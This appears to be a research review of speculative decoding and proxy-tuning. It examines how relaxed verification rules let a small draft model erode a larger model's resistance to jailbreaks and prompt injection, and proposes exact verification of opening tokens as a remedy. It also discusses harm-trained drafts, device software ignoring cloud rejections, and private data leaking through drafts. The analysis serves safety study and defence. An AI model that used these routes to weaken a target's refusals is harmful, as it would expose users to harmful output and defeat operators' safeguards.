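With relaxed verification, the Qwen3 pair retained an average of 74.4% of the target's advantage over the draft on the security tests and 90.5% on coding and mathematics. The Llama pair retained 71.9% and 86.6%.

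The next table gives the scores of the separate models. Its "relaxed" columns convert the average retention on each test back into a score.

| Test | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3 pair, relaxed | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama pair, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks resisted | 19.5% | 89.5% | 74% | 10.5% | 91.5% | 66% |
| Prompt injections resisted | 3.0% | 82.0% | 58% | 6.0% | 83.0% | 64% |
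| HumanEval solved | 39.6% | 85.4% | 80% | 42.7% | 70.1% | 65% |
| GSM8K solved | 50.0% | 93.0% | 90% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 79% |

Jailbreak success rose from 10.5% to about 26% with Qwen3 and from 8.5% to about 34% with Llama, while accuracy on the ability tests fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points. An operator who checked only coding and mathematics could easily miss the change. Part of the gap between the security and ability results arises because the drafts trail their targets by 70 to 81 points on security but by only 27 to 46 on ability. The gap remains when the results are measured by retention, which corrects for this difference.

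The choice of ability tests may somewhat exaggerate the gap between ability and security losses, because GSM8K is easy for current models. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* found that one relaxed rule lowered accuracy by 0.38 percentage points on GSM8K and 6.67 on AIME, a much harder mathematics competition.

Zhang and colleagues also report that security often starts to fall at an acceptance rate of about 0.3, while for several rules ability holds up until about 0.7. This comparison is weaker evidence than the averages because the two models seem to disagree far more on the security prompts. Exact verification sped up the Qwen3 pair by only about 5% on the security tests, against 65% on HumanEval and 81% on GSM8K. When the models disagree this much, even a modest acceptance rate forces the output away from the target, which accounts for some of the earlier decline in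 security.

In these experiments, relaxing the rule added speed mainly on prompts where the target was rejecting the draft's tokens for good reason, which is a practical problem. The Qwen3 pair's average speedup rose from 1.05 to 1.49 on the security tests, but only from 1.81 to 1.82 on GSM8K. The Llama pair's speedup on HumanEval stayed at 1.85.

### Why some rules lose less

The six rules differ widely in how much security they lose.

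| Rule | Keeps a drafted token if | Jailbreak retention, Qwen3 / Llama | Injection retention, Qwen3 / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| LossySD | the exact rule would, with a constant added to the probability | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.66 / 0.76 |
| BiLD | the draft is confident and the target's probability passes a threshold | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.72 |
| SpecCascade | it passes a check against a blend of the two models | 0.57 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.72 |
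| FSD | the two distributions are close enough | 0.93 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| FLy | it is the target's first choice, or the target is uncertain | 0.83 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.75 |
| MARS | it is the target's first choice, or a close second | 0.99 / 0.82 | 0.87 / 0.85 |

Even exact verification did not score exactly 1 on these tests, so small differences between rules mean little. Still, MARS had the highest retention in every column. It sped up the Qwen3 pair by only 1.13 times on the security tests, but by 1.78 times on HumanEval and 1.86 times on GSM8K, about as much as the other rules. MARS never keeps a token that the target ranks below second, so it gains little speed where the draft model favors tokens to which the target gives very low probability.

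Accuracy results support the same explanation. Wang and colleagues examined the extra tokens accepted under five relaxed rules. For four of the rules, the target gave these tokens a median probability of 0.01 to 0.09, and accuracy fell by 3 to 21 percentage points on average. The fifth rule accepted mostly the target's first or second choices, and accuracy fell by only half a point on average. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* found that capping tokens that the draft proposes far too often was enough to keep coding accuracy close to that of exact verification.

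The name of a verification rule doesn't reliably indicate how safe it is. A version of SpecCascade was the best rule in the accuracy study by Wang and colleagues, but SpecCascade did worst with Qwen3 in the security study. The two groups used different settings and may also have used different versions of the rule. On AgentDojo, a test in which a model has to finish a task despite injected instructions meant to divert it, Zhang and colleagues measured a retention of only 0.17 for SpecCascade and 0.93 for BiLD, again with the Qwen3 pair.

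### Why the first tokens matter most

To explain the difference between security and ability, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how much a relaxed rule can change a system's average score on any test scored from 0 to 1:

|relaxed score − exact score| ≤ d₁ · s₁ + d₂ · s₂ + … + d_T · s_T

T is the length of the answer in tokens. The deviation d_t is the total variation distance between the relaxed output distribution and the target's distribution at position t. The sensitivity s_t is the most that the choice of token at position t can change the expected final score, if the target generates everything after it. Both are worst cases over all possible preceding text.

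The proof switches one position at a time from the exact rule to the relaxed one. Switching position t moves a share d_t of the probability from some tokens to others, which changes the expected score by at most s_t per unit of probability moved. Adding up these changes gives the bound.

In Setting A, suppose that "Sorry" always leads to a refusal, "Sure" always leads to compliance and "Well" leads to each half the time. The target alone refuses 75% of requests. If only the first token is relaxed, with 0.25 added to the acceptance probabilities, the system refuses 55%. The deviation is 0.20 and the sensitivity is 1, so the bound allows a fall of at most 20 percentage points, which is the fall that occurs here. The same deviation at a later position would not change the refusal rate if the token chosen there no longer affected whether the model complied.

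Zhang and colleagues then estimated both quantities. The deviation was largest in the first few tokens on both the security and ability tests, and then fell quickly. On the security tests, sensitivity was also concentrated in the first tokens, so the deviation was largest where the output was most sensitive to it. On coding and mathematics, sensitivity was spread more evenly over the answer. A wrong step late in a calculation can still spoil the result, whereas a reply that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. Earlier studies had found a similar dependence on the opening in models running alone.

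The sensitivity estimates are approximate. At each tested position, the researchers took the target's most probable tokens, let the target finish the answer several times from each, and compared the average scores. This method can miss the effect of a token that the target considers very unlikely but the draft proposes often. The bound is also only an upper limit, and over a long answer its many small terms can add up to more than 1, which makes it uninformative.

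### Exact verification for the opening

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose SecureSD, which applies the exact rule to the first L tokens of the reply and the relaxed rule to the rest. The count does not restart with each round of drafting. In Setting A, L = 1 is enough to return the first word to the target's distribution.

The table shows the average gain in retention over the same six relaxed rules without the remedy.

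| Exact tokens, L | Qwen3, jailbreaks | Qwen3, injections | Llama, jailbreaks | Llama, injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.270 | +0.114 | +0.042 | +0.099 |
| 2 | +0.279 | +0.152 | +0.096 | +0.109 |
| 4 | +0.282 | +0.213 | +0.321 | +0.140 |
| 8 | +0.285 | +0.224 | +0.325 | +0.135 |

For Qwen3, a single exact token (L = 1) recovers nearly all the lost resistance to jailbreaks, but on prompt injection the gain almost doubles between L = 1 and L = 8. Llama needs about four exact tokens on jailbreaks, where the gain rises from 0.096 at L = 2 to 0.321 at L = 4. This fits the measured deviations, which faded more slowly over the reply for Llama than for Qwen3. Even with eight exact tokens, Llama's average retention on prompt injection is only about 0.89, compared with 0.98 under fully exact verification.

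The remedy reduced the speedup only slightly. At L = 4 the average speedup fell by at most 0.026 on any of the four tests, for example from 1.50 to about 1.47, and at L = 8 it fell by up to 0.052. Average retention on coding and mathematics changed by between −0.009 and +0.046 across all the values of L. The remedy also helped at higher temperatures. With L = 1, the Qwen3 pair gained between 0.238 and 0.274 on jailbreaks at every temperature tested from 0 to 1.

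Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of L on a small sample before deployment, and choosing a fairly large value when no suitable sample exists. Eight exact tokens reduce speed very little, so a lower value is hardly worth risking untested.

### Larger target models

Zhang and colleagues also paired the same small drafts with much larger targets, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives average retention over the six rules, without and with the remedy.

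| Test | Qwen3 0.6B/32B, without | Qwen3 0.6B/32B, with | Llama 1B/70B, without | Llama 1B/70B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.727 | 0.973 | 0.571 | 0.690 |
| Prompt injections | 0.652 | 0.855 | 0.512 | 0.956 |
| HumanEval | 0.653 | 0.627 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| GSM8K | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.791 | 0.791 |

A larger target did not make the system more resistant to its draft's influence. Retention on the security tests was lower than with the 8-billion-parameter targets, and it fell most for Llama. Operators also have more reason to relax verification with a larger target, since speedups for the 70-billion-parameter target ranged from about 3.2 to 3.9 times.

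However, the contrast between security and ability mostly disappears on coding. With Qwen3-32B, HumanEval retention was as low as prompt-injection retention, and with Llama-3.3-70B it was the lowest of the four. Retention on mathematics was higher in both cases. An operator running HumanEval on either large system would probably have noticed a problem, so the claim that ability tests hide the damage fits the smaller pairs better.

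The remedy still improved every security score, but unevenly. The Llama system recovered most of its resistance to prompt injection and much less of its resistance to jailbreaks. On jailbreaks, the Qwen3 system's speedup fell from 1.99 to 1.75, a larger drop than any in the tests with smaller targets.

### Drafts trained to be harmful

The drafts in these experiments were small models with weak safeguards, and nobody had trained them to be harmful. The Llama draft was the same model that Kadadekar used as an ordinary draft. Running alone, it refused 93% of plain harmful requests in Kadadekar's study but resisted only 10.5% of the jailbreaks in this one. A draft can therefore look safe on a simple refusal test and still make a system with relaxed verification less safe.

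A draft trained on flipped preferences could extend the problem to plain requests. An ordinary draft often refuses these, as the target does, so relaxing the rule changes little. Kadadekar's flipped draft refused almost none of them, so it would disagree with the target much more often and give a relaxed rule far more harmful proposals to accept. Neither study tested this. Zhang and colleagues used relaxed rules but gave each target only one draft, and Kadadekar swapped the drafts only where the rule amounted to exact matching.

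By the output formula, adding 0.25 to each acceptance probability can raise a token's probability by at most 0.25 at any one position, but a harmful draft can propose another token at the next. If, at each of the first four positions, it proposed a token to which the target gives zero probability, at least one of those tokens would be accepted in 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, of replies. This figure doesn't directly measure how many harmful answers an experiment would find, because one such token need not turn a refusal into compliance.

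The remedy might also work less well with a draft trained towards harm. After an exact opening that begins a refusal, an ordinary draft will probably continue the refusal, so relaxing the rule from there is fairly safe. A harm-trained draft might keep proposing tokens that abandon the refusal later in the reply, where the relaxed rule applies. Testing the remedy against such a draft would show whether a few exact tokens are enough, or whether they work only because an ordinary draft continues the refusal.

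## A preference-trained or personalised draft with a rule that favours it

Relaxed verification lets a draft model's preferences influence the output as a side effect of gaining speed. Reward-shifted speculative sampling and SpecSteer do this on purpose. Reward-shifted speculative sampling uses a draft with preference training that the target lacks. SpecSteer uses a draft that runs on the user's device and reads private history that the target does not receive. Both systems aim for the tilted distribution, and both decide whether to keep a drafted token by comparing the target with an untuned copy of the draft.

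### How the tuned draft's probability cancels

Li and colleagues introduced reward-shifted speculative sampling in August 2025. They first fine-tuned a small model on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Then they trained it on the pairs by direct preference optimization. The model is the untuned p⁻ before this second step and the tuned draft p⁺ after it.

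The exact rule, min(1, q(x)/p⁺(x)), would waste this training, because the output would still have the target's unaligned distribution. It would also be slow. The acceptance rate fell from 0.42 to 0.13 for OPT-13B with a 350-million-parameter draft, and it also fell sharply for OPT-6.7B.

To produce the tilted distribution t instead, the exact rule needs t(x) in place of q(x). Since t(x) = q(x) · p⁺(x) / (Z · p⁻(x)), the tuned draft's probability appears above and below the line and cancels:

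min(1, t(x)/p⁺(x)) = min(1, q(x) / (Z · p⁻(x)))

Li and colleagues leave out the scaling constant Z and keep a drafted token with probability

min(1, q(x)/p⁻(x))

The tuned draft still affects the output, because it chooses what to propose. But the test depends only on whether the target finds the token less likely than the untuned small model does. After a rejection, the program draws a replacement from

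r(x) = p⁺(x) · max(0, q(x)/p⁻(x) − 1) / S

where S makes the probabilities sum to one. Replacements therefore come only from tokens that the target rates above the untuned small model, and among these the tuned draft's favorites get more weight. If every drafted token survives, the round ends without an extra token, since drawing one from the target would bring back its untuned preferences.

Both formulas use p⁻, so the system has to run the untuned small model as well as the draft and the target. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as the first of its kind to need only a draft and a target.

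### The missing constant

The method comes with a theorem that it generates each response with exactly its probability under the tilted distribution. Setting B, where the untuned target would usually comply and the small tuned model would usually refuse, is a counterexample to the theorem.

| First token | Tuned draft proposes it | Rule keeps it if proposed | Proposed and kept | Drawn as replacement | Output | Tilted distribution |
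|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.643 |
| Sure | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.250 |
| Well | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.107 |

The method mostly achieves its designers' goal, raising refusals from 20% to 60%, but its output differs from the tilted distribution by 5 percentage points.

One line of the proof wrongly assumes that the unscaled product, w(x) = q(x) · p⁺(x)/p⁻(x), sums to 1 over the vocabulary. It sums to Z, which is why t(x) = w(x)/Z. The proof correctly shows that a token reaches the output as an accepted proposal with probability min(p⁺(x), w(x)), so the chance of a rejection is 1 minus the sum of these minimums. It then replaces the 1 with Z. In Setting B, Z is 0.933, so the proof equates a rejection probability of 0.10 with a quantity that is actually 0.033.

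Because the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability under every model, the theorem holds for a token only if Z = 1. Suppose the target gives some token x a lower probability than the untuned small model does. Then x is never chosen as a replacement, so its output probability is w(x), whereas the tilted distribution gives it w(x)/Z. If there is no such token, the target and the untuned model must be identical, so Z is also 1.

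The problem is easy to miss because Li and colleagues assume in their theorem that the tuned draft equals the untuned draft times an exponential of the reward, with no constant in front. This is harmless for the small model, because adding a suitable number to the reward makes its constant 1. But the same adjusted reward is then applied to the target, whose constant, Z, need not be 1. If Z were 1 at every position, the theorem would hold for whole answers as well as single tokens, because multiplying the products for the separate tokens would give the product for the whole answer.

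In Setting B the error is small, but it grows as the target disagrees more strongly with the preference training, so it is largest for the targets that most need steering. If the target opened with "Sorry" only 2% of the time, "Sure" 88% and "Well" 10%, with the small models unchanged, Z would fall to 0.45. The tilted distribution would then refuse 13% of requests, while the method would refuse only 6%.

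Restoring the constant takes little extra computation, because the replacement formula already requires the full distributions of all three models, and Z is the sum of w(x) over the vocabulary. Mitchell and colleagues' 2023 drafting system already included it. At each drafted position, that system samples a token from the tilted distribution, using a random seed fixed by the position, and it keeps the drafted tokens until one differs from the sampled token. It therefore generates the same samples as decoding without a draft.

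*Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025) also reaches an approximate guarantee, but it uses a separate reward model, so its draft model needs no preference training. The small model drafts whole reasoning steps, and the reward model scores them. The method adjusts each score for how likely the step is under the large and small models, and accepts the step if the adjusted score passes a threshold.

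### Rewards, calls and times

The method may still be useful despite its flawed theorem, and Li and colleagues also measured its results. They mainly compared it with best-of-N, which generates N answers with the target and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.8, with a limit of 128 tokens, and scored by a reward model built on Llama-7B and trained on HH-RLHF.

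| Target and draft | Method | Reward | Target calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Qwama-0.5B | Target alone | 5.63 | 128 | 6.5 |
| | Ordinary speculative decoding | 5.74 | 58.6 | 7.6 |
| | Reward-shifted | 6.14 | 86.2 | 10.7 |
| | Best-of-10 | 6.37 | 1,280 | 58.0 |
| OPT-6.7B, OPT-125M | Target alone | 3.21 | 128 | 5.5 |
| | Ordinary speculative decoding | 2.00 | 41.7 | 3.1 |
| | Reward-shifted | 3.88 | 115 | 7.8 |
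| | Best-of-5 | 3.28 | 640 | 22.7 |
| OPT-13B, OPT-350M | Target alone | 3.13 | 128 | 9.5 |
| | Ordinary speculative decoding | 3.85 | 108.5 | 14.9 |
| | Reward-shifted | 4.06 | 112.5 | 13.6 |
| | Best-of-5 | 3.49 | 640 | 69.4 |

The method scored a higher reward than the target alone in all three pairs. With the OPT models it also beat best-of-5, but with Llama-3-8B it scored lower than best-of-10 and two more efficient reward-guided searches, which scored 6.44 and 6.41. The method was reported to be 2.9 to 5.4 times faster than best-of-N, but it took 42% to 65% longer than running the target alone.

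It was slow because the rule rejected so many draft tokens. Assuming that answers reached the 128-token limit, as the target's own did, each target pass on the OPT pairs yielded only about 1.1 tokens. At least three quarters of the text must then have come from the replacement distribution, compared with only a tenth in Setting B. The OPT results therefore depend heavily on the replacement step, which is also the step that the missing constant impairs.

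The rows for ordinary speculative decoding give a more serious reason to doubt the gains claimed for reward-shifted sampling. Ordinary speculative decoding preserves the target's distribution, so its reward should match the target's, apart from chance. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) describes a second common variant that also preserves the distribution. It always drafts the small model's top choice and accepts it with the probability the target assigns to it. Yet in these rows the method scored 1.21 below the target on OPT-6.7B and 0.72 above it on OPT-13B. The gains claimed for reward-shifted sampling are 0.67 on OPT-6.7B and 0.93 on OPT-13B.

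If these gaps are due to chance, a single run is too noisy to establish gains of similar size. If they are due to a fault in the code, the same fault could affect reward-shifted sampling, which modifies the same procedure. The call counts weakly suggest a cause other than chance. The OPT-13B pair had a higher acceptance rate than the OPT-6.7B pair with either version of its draft, so it should have needed fewer target calls at the same draft length. Instead, it needed 2.6 times as many. If answers on OPT-6.7B stopped early, that could explain both its low call count and its low reward.

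The drafts' own scores make the OPT gains harder to explain. Preference training was supposed to move the drafts toward higher reward, but it lowered the reward of OPT-125M from 3.55 to 3.18 and that of OPT-350M from 3.59 to 3.45. Only Qwama-0.5B improved, from 3.49 to 3.75, which was still below the 4.29 scored by its original pretrained version. Li and colleagues also found that the OPT-13B system did best when they weakened the tuned draft's influence on replacements by raising p⁺ to a power below 0.5, although the theory calls for a power of 1.

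That leaves the Llama pair as the best evidence. Its draft improved with training, ordinary speculative decoding came within 0.11 of the untrained target, and the method scored 6.14, a gain of 0.51 over the target's 5.63. Li and colleagues also note that the method beat two versions of Llama-3-8B that others had trained on preferences, which scored 4.85 and 5.62, and they take this as a sign that it approaches the theoretical optimum. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because neither trained model scored higher than the untrained target.

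### A draft that knows the user

In *SpecSteer* (Lv, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the small model has information that the large one lacks. The user wants personalised writing from a large cloud model without uploading emails, reviews or other history. The tuned model p⁺ is a small model on the user's device that can read this history, and p⁻ is the same small model without access to it. The cloud runs the large target model and its own copy of p⁻.

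Exact verification works badly here because the target has no access to the private facts. Suppose the user's favorite restaurant is called Gino's, and the small model with access to the history gives that name a probability of 0.60. The target might give it 0.001. The exact rule would keep the name once in 600 attempts on average. If the small model without the history also gives it 0.001, the ratio of the target's probability to that model's is 1, and a ratio test keeps the name every time.

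The acceptance probability is

min(1, q(x) / (λ · p⁻(x)))

The rule replaces Z, which changes from token to token, with a fixed strictness setting λ (0.5 by default). Lv and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, which they use because the cloud cannot compute Z without the private distribution. Raising λ makes the target reject more of the draft's tokens.

When the cloud rejects a token, SpecSteer discards the rest of the draft and draws the next token from merged logits:

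target's logits + β · (logits of p⁺ − logits of p⁻)

With β at its default of 1, SpecSteer draws the replacement token from the tilted distribution itself. This keeps the correction personalised, since drawing from the target alone would lose what the user's history contributed. But unlike the exact rule's replacement step, this step can draw any token, including those whose full probability already comes from accepted proposals. SpecSteer's output therefore differs from the tilted distribution even if λ equals Z, unless it never rejects a proposal.

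The next table compares the rules in Setting B, with the safety-tuned small model in the role of the personalised draft.

| Rule | Sorry | Sure | Well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Reward-shifted sampling | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| SpecSteer, λ = 1 | 0.664 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| SpecSteer, λ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.643 | 0.250 | 0.107 |

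At the default λ of 0.5, the cloud accepts every possible proposal in this example, and the output is simply the draft's own distribution.

The device and the cloud split the work so that little data crosses the network. The device sends the drafted tokens, and the cloud computes both probabilities and replies with an acceptance or a rejection. After a rejection, the cloud also sends its part of the merged logits for 32 tokens, and the device adds its private part and draws the next token. The cloud's list contains the tokens with the highest value of the target's logit minus β times the untuned model's. A private name may not be on this list, and the recovery step then cannot produce it.

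### Does the cloud model help?

In a pilot study, Lv and colleagues tested whether a small model on the user's device could perform well without a large one. They gave Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen2.5-1.5B access to user history through retrieval, fine-tuning and combinations of the two, then compared them on six writing tasks with 32-billion-parameter models from the same families that had no access to the history. They scored the outputs with ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, which measure the overlap in words and word sequences with the user's own text. The large models beat every version of the small ones on 22 of 24 scores.

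Some margins were small, such as 40.18 against 39.98 on writing abstracts. On three simpler tasks, user history often mattered more than model size. In one classification task, fine-tuning on user history raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 2% to 85%, while the 32-billion-parameter model without the history reached 16%. The argument for involving the cloud therefore depends on longer writing tasks.

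In the main tests, the draft usually got the history by retrieving relevant documents. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for the draft with history, the target without it, and the two combined by SpecSteer.

| Draft and target | Abstracts | Reviews | Topic writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B and 32B | 39.9 / 40.2 / 41.4 | 23.2 / 31.2 / 33.0 | 25.5 / 29.5 / 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 32B | 36.8 / 38.5 / 39.7 | 26.4 / 31.7 / 32.7 | 24.5 / 29.1 / 30.2 |
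| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 41.4 / 40.2 / 43.9 | 32.8 / 31.2 / 34.8 | 29.0 / 29.5 / 29.4 |
| Llama, 1B and 8B | 37.9 / 39.0 / 39.5 | 30.5 / 31.7 / 31.9 | 23.1 / 27.8 / 24.3 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B and 32B, fine-tuned draft | 33.0 / 40.2 / 34.3 | 22.2 / 31.2 / 26.3 | 14.2 / 29.5 / 16.8 |

The combination usually beat both of its parts. The gains over the target are modest, at one to two points for the smallest Qwen drafts, but they look larger than the noise. Ordinary speculative decoding, which should reproduce the target's text, scored within 0.4 points of the target on all three tasks. This is a much better check than the one in the study of reward-shifted sampling. However, the scores measure how closely the text resembles the user's writing, not whether it is correct or well reasoned. Lv and colleagues also give no quality score for a cloud model that reads the user's history, so it is unclear how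 much quality a user gives up for privacy.

The last row of the table is a real swap test because it keeps the target, rule and untuned small model of the first row, but its draft learned the history through fine-tuning instead of retrieval. Fine-tuning damaged the small model, and the combined system's score on topic writing fell from 30.8 to 16.8. The target alone scored 29.5, so a user would have been much better off without the draft. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't fully recover when fine-tuning ruins the draft.

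SpecSteer handled irrelevant documents much better. When Lv and colleagues added some to the draft's prompt, the draft alone scored 23.5 on reviews and the combined system scored 31.8, slightly above the target alone. The ratio test may explain the difference. Once repetitive or broken text has entered the answer, the target and the untuned small model may both assign high probability to more of it, so the ratio gives no reason to reject it.

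### The 2.36-fold speedup

The headline speedup comes from a looser setting than the quality scores above. Lv and colleagues measured the following results with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 32 billion parameters.

| λ | Tokens kept, range over tasks | Speedup | Abstracts | Reviews | Topic writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37–43% | 1.12 | 41.9 | 33.7 | 30.5 |
| 0.5 | 53–57% | 1.74 | 41.4 | 33.0 | 30.8 |
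| 0.1 | 74–86% | 2.36 | 41.2 | 32.4 | 29.9 |
| 0.01 | 77–87% | 2.43 | 40.9 | 32.0 | 29.2 |

The baseline is the target model alone, which generated 22.6 tokens per second. Ordinary speculative decoding ran at 0.98 times that speed because its exact acceptance rule rejected most of what the history had added to the draft. Merging the logits at every token, without drafting, ran at most at 0.71 times the baseline speed. SpecSteer merges them only after a rejection.

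Reducing λ from 1.0 to 0.1 lowers scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. At 0.01, the target can reject only tokens to which it assigns less than a hundredth of the probability that the untuned small model does. Even then, the combined system scored 32.0 on reviews, against 23.2 for the draft alone, so a few corrections seem to account for most of the large model's contribution on that task. Scores held up when β, the steering strength in the recovery step, was between 0.5 and 2, but at 2.5 they fell below those of the target alone.

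The system also reduces computation when the history is long, because only the small model processes it. Lv and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 tokens of history, generating 100 tokens takes 2.5 trillion operations at the default λ, compared with 6.6 trillion for a cloud model that processes the full history.

### What the drafts reveal

Even if the history stays on the device, its contents can reach the cloud, because the device sends every drafted token there. If the draft contains "Gino's", the cloud receives the name. Rejected tokens leak information too, even though they never appear in the answer. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) tested this by planting a six-digit secret in the private context of a draft model under exact verification. The secret never appeared in an answer, but in 5 of 48 sessions all six digits reached the cloud inside rejected drafts.

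SpecSteer differs from that system, and its leakage could be higher or lower. The cancellation of p⁺ only lets the cloud run the test without the private distribution. Lv and colleagues suggest that operators could add separate protections for the tokens.

### What the target can still veto

The ratio rules reject a token only if the target gives it a low probability compared with the untuned small model, whereas in exact verification a low probability from the target is enough. A private restaurant name can therefore pass, but so can a false statement or a harmful instruction if both models give it an equally low probability.

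The target's control therefore depends on a third model, the untuned small model, which generates none of the output. In Setting A, the refusing target opens with "Sure" 20% of the time and the misaligned draft 80% of the time. The next table shows how often the combined system opens with "Sure" for each of two untuned small models.

| Untuned small model (Sorry, Sure, Well) | Reward-shifted | SpecSteer, λ = 0.5 | SpecSteer, λ = 0.1 |
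|---|---|---|---|
| Usually complies (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) | 27% | 64% | 80% |
| Refuses like the target (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the untuned model usually complies, the target's reluctance stands out, and reward-shifted sampling stays close to the target's own 20%. The missing constant helps here, since the tilted distribution would give 40%. But if the untuned model refuses as often as the target does, every ratio is 1, the rule keeps every proposal, and the draft alone determines the output. This is the intended result, because the method assumes that when the two untuned models agree, training would have changed the large one just as it changed the small one, whether or not that change is an improvement.

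The second row is also the more realistic case. Someone who wanted a harmful draft could start from an ordinary chat model that already refuses harmful requests, as Kadadekar did. Before Kadadekar trained it on flipped preferences, that model refused them even more often than the target did. If the same difference holds for the models' first tokens, the target would give an opening such as "Sure" a higher probability than the untuned small model does, and a ratio rule would always keep it. Neither Li and colleagues nor Lv and colleagues tested a draft trained towards harm.

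Reward-shifted sampling also never replaces a rejected token with the same token, because it rejects a token only when the target gives it a lower probability than the untuned small model does. SpecSteer can choose the rejected token again, since its recovery step samples from merged logits that still favor the draft's choices. Suppose the draft gives a token a probability of 0.90, the untuned small model 0.20 and the target 0.15. With λ = 1, the cloud rejects the token a quarter of the time, but its weight in the merged distribution is still 0.15 × 0.90/0.20, or 0.675. If tuning lowered the draft's probabilities for all other tokens by the same factor, their combined weight is 0.85 × 0.10/0.80, or about 0.11, and the recovery step picks the rejected token again 86% of the time.

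The recovery step runs on the user's device, so the cloud cannot enforce its rejections. Modified software on the device could ignore them and continue from the draft model's rejected token. This hardly matters for personalised writing, because the user has no reason to sabotage the result. But an operator who relied on the cloud model to refuse harmful requests would need a check that the device cannot skip.

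## Adding a small model's training to a large model's scores

Reward-shifted sampling and SpecSteer approximate the tilted distribution by having a tuned draft model propose tokens. Proxy-tuning, which Liu and colleagues introduced in January 2024, computes the tilted distribution at every token and samples from it directly, without a draft model.

### The sum at each token

At each step, the program subtracts the small untuned model's logits from the small tuned model's and adds the difference to the large model's logits. This multiplies the large model's probability for each token x by p⁺(x)/p⁻(x), the ratio of the tuned small model's probability to the untuned one's, and the softmax rescales the products to sum to one. The program then draws a token and adds it to the text that all three models take as input for the next step.

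The next table works through the sum for Setting B, where the small pair supplies the safety training that the target lacks.

| First token | Target, q | Ratio p⁺/p⁻ | Change in logit | Product | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.20 | 3 | +1.10 | 0.600 | 0.643 |
| Sure | 0.70 | 1/3 | −1.10 | 0.233 | 0.250 |
| Well | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.107 |

The products sum to 0.933, and dividing by this total gives the output. "Well" gains a little only because of the rescaling.

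### Turning the strength up

A strength factor α can multiply the difference before the program adds it, which raises the ratio to the power α.

| Strength, α | Sorry | Sure | Well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.407 | 0.475 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 0.643 | 0.250 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.910 | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 0.977 | 0.005 | 0.018 |

At a strength of α = 2, the system opens with "Sorry" 91% of the time, although the small tuned model does so only 60%. As α grows without limit, all the probability moves to the token with the largest ratio, however low its probability under the target model.

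That token may have a large ratio by accident. Suppose tuning raised a rare token's probability in the small model from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Its ratio is 100, so a strength of 2 multiplies its weight by 10,000. If the target gave it a probability of 0.0001, its weight is now 1, equal to the total for the whole vocabulary before the adjustment.

Liu and colleagues left the factor α out of their main experiments but varied it from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA. The share of true answers kept rising with α, but the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering made the model decline more questions.

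The same sum can be written as the small tuned model's logits plus the difference between the large and small untuned models' logits. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) applies the factor to this difference instead and fixes it at 0.8. A factor of 0 leaves only the small tuned model, and a larger factor gives the large model more influence. The two placements give the same result only when the factor is 1. The method also uses the sum while training the small model, and the paper warns that too large a factor can make the small model learn the large one's noise.

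### What access it needs

The sum requires a score from the target for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can be logits or log probabilities, because the two differ only by a constant that the softmax removes.

Many commercial services reveal less than this. When Liu and colleagues tried the method on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written answer. They therefore used multiple-choice questions about recent news, where only the letters A to D matter. The small pair was Llama-2-7B before and after further training on news articles. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the small tuned model scored only 37.2% alone. The test favored the method because the researchers had found the training articles by searching for the test questions, yet the gain was small.

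Some newer methods don't need a shared vocabulary. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, matched each token to the most similarly spelled one in the other vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* converts each model into one that predicts the next byte, so any three models have the same 256 options, though generating text byte by byte is slower.

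### The Llama 2 results

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues used Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. They applied proxy-tuning to the untuned 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, using the 7-billion-parameter model before and after Meta's chat training as the small pair. They compared the results with Meta's own chat versions of the large models, which were tuned directly. The "gap closed" is the gain from proxy-tuning divided by the gain from direct tuning.

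| Test | 70B untuned | 7B tuned, alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B directly tuned | Gap closed, 70B | Gap closed, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, instructions (win rate) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 95% |
| GSM8K, math problems | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 77% |
| ToxiGen, toxic answers (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |
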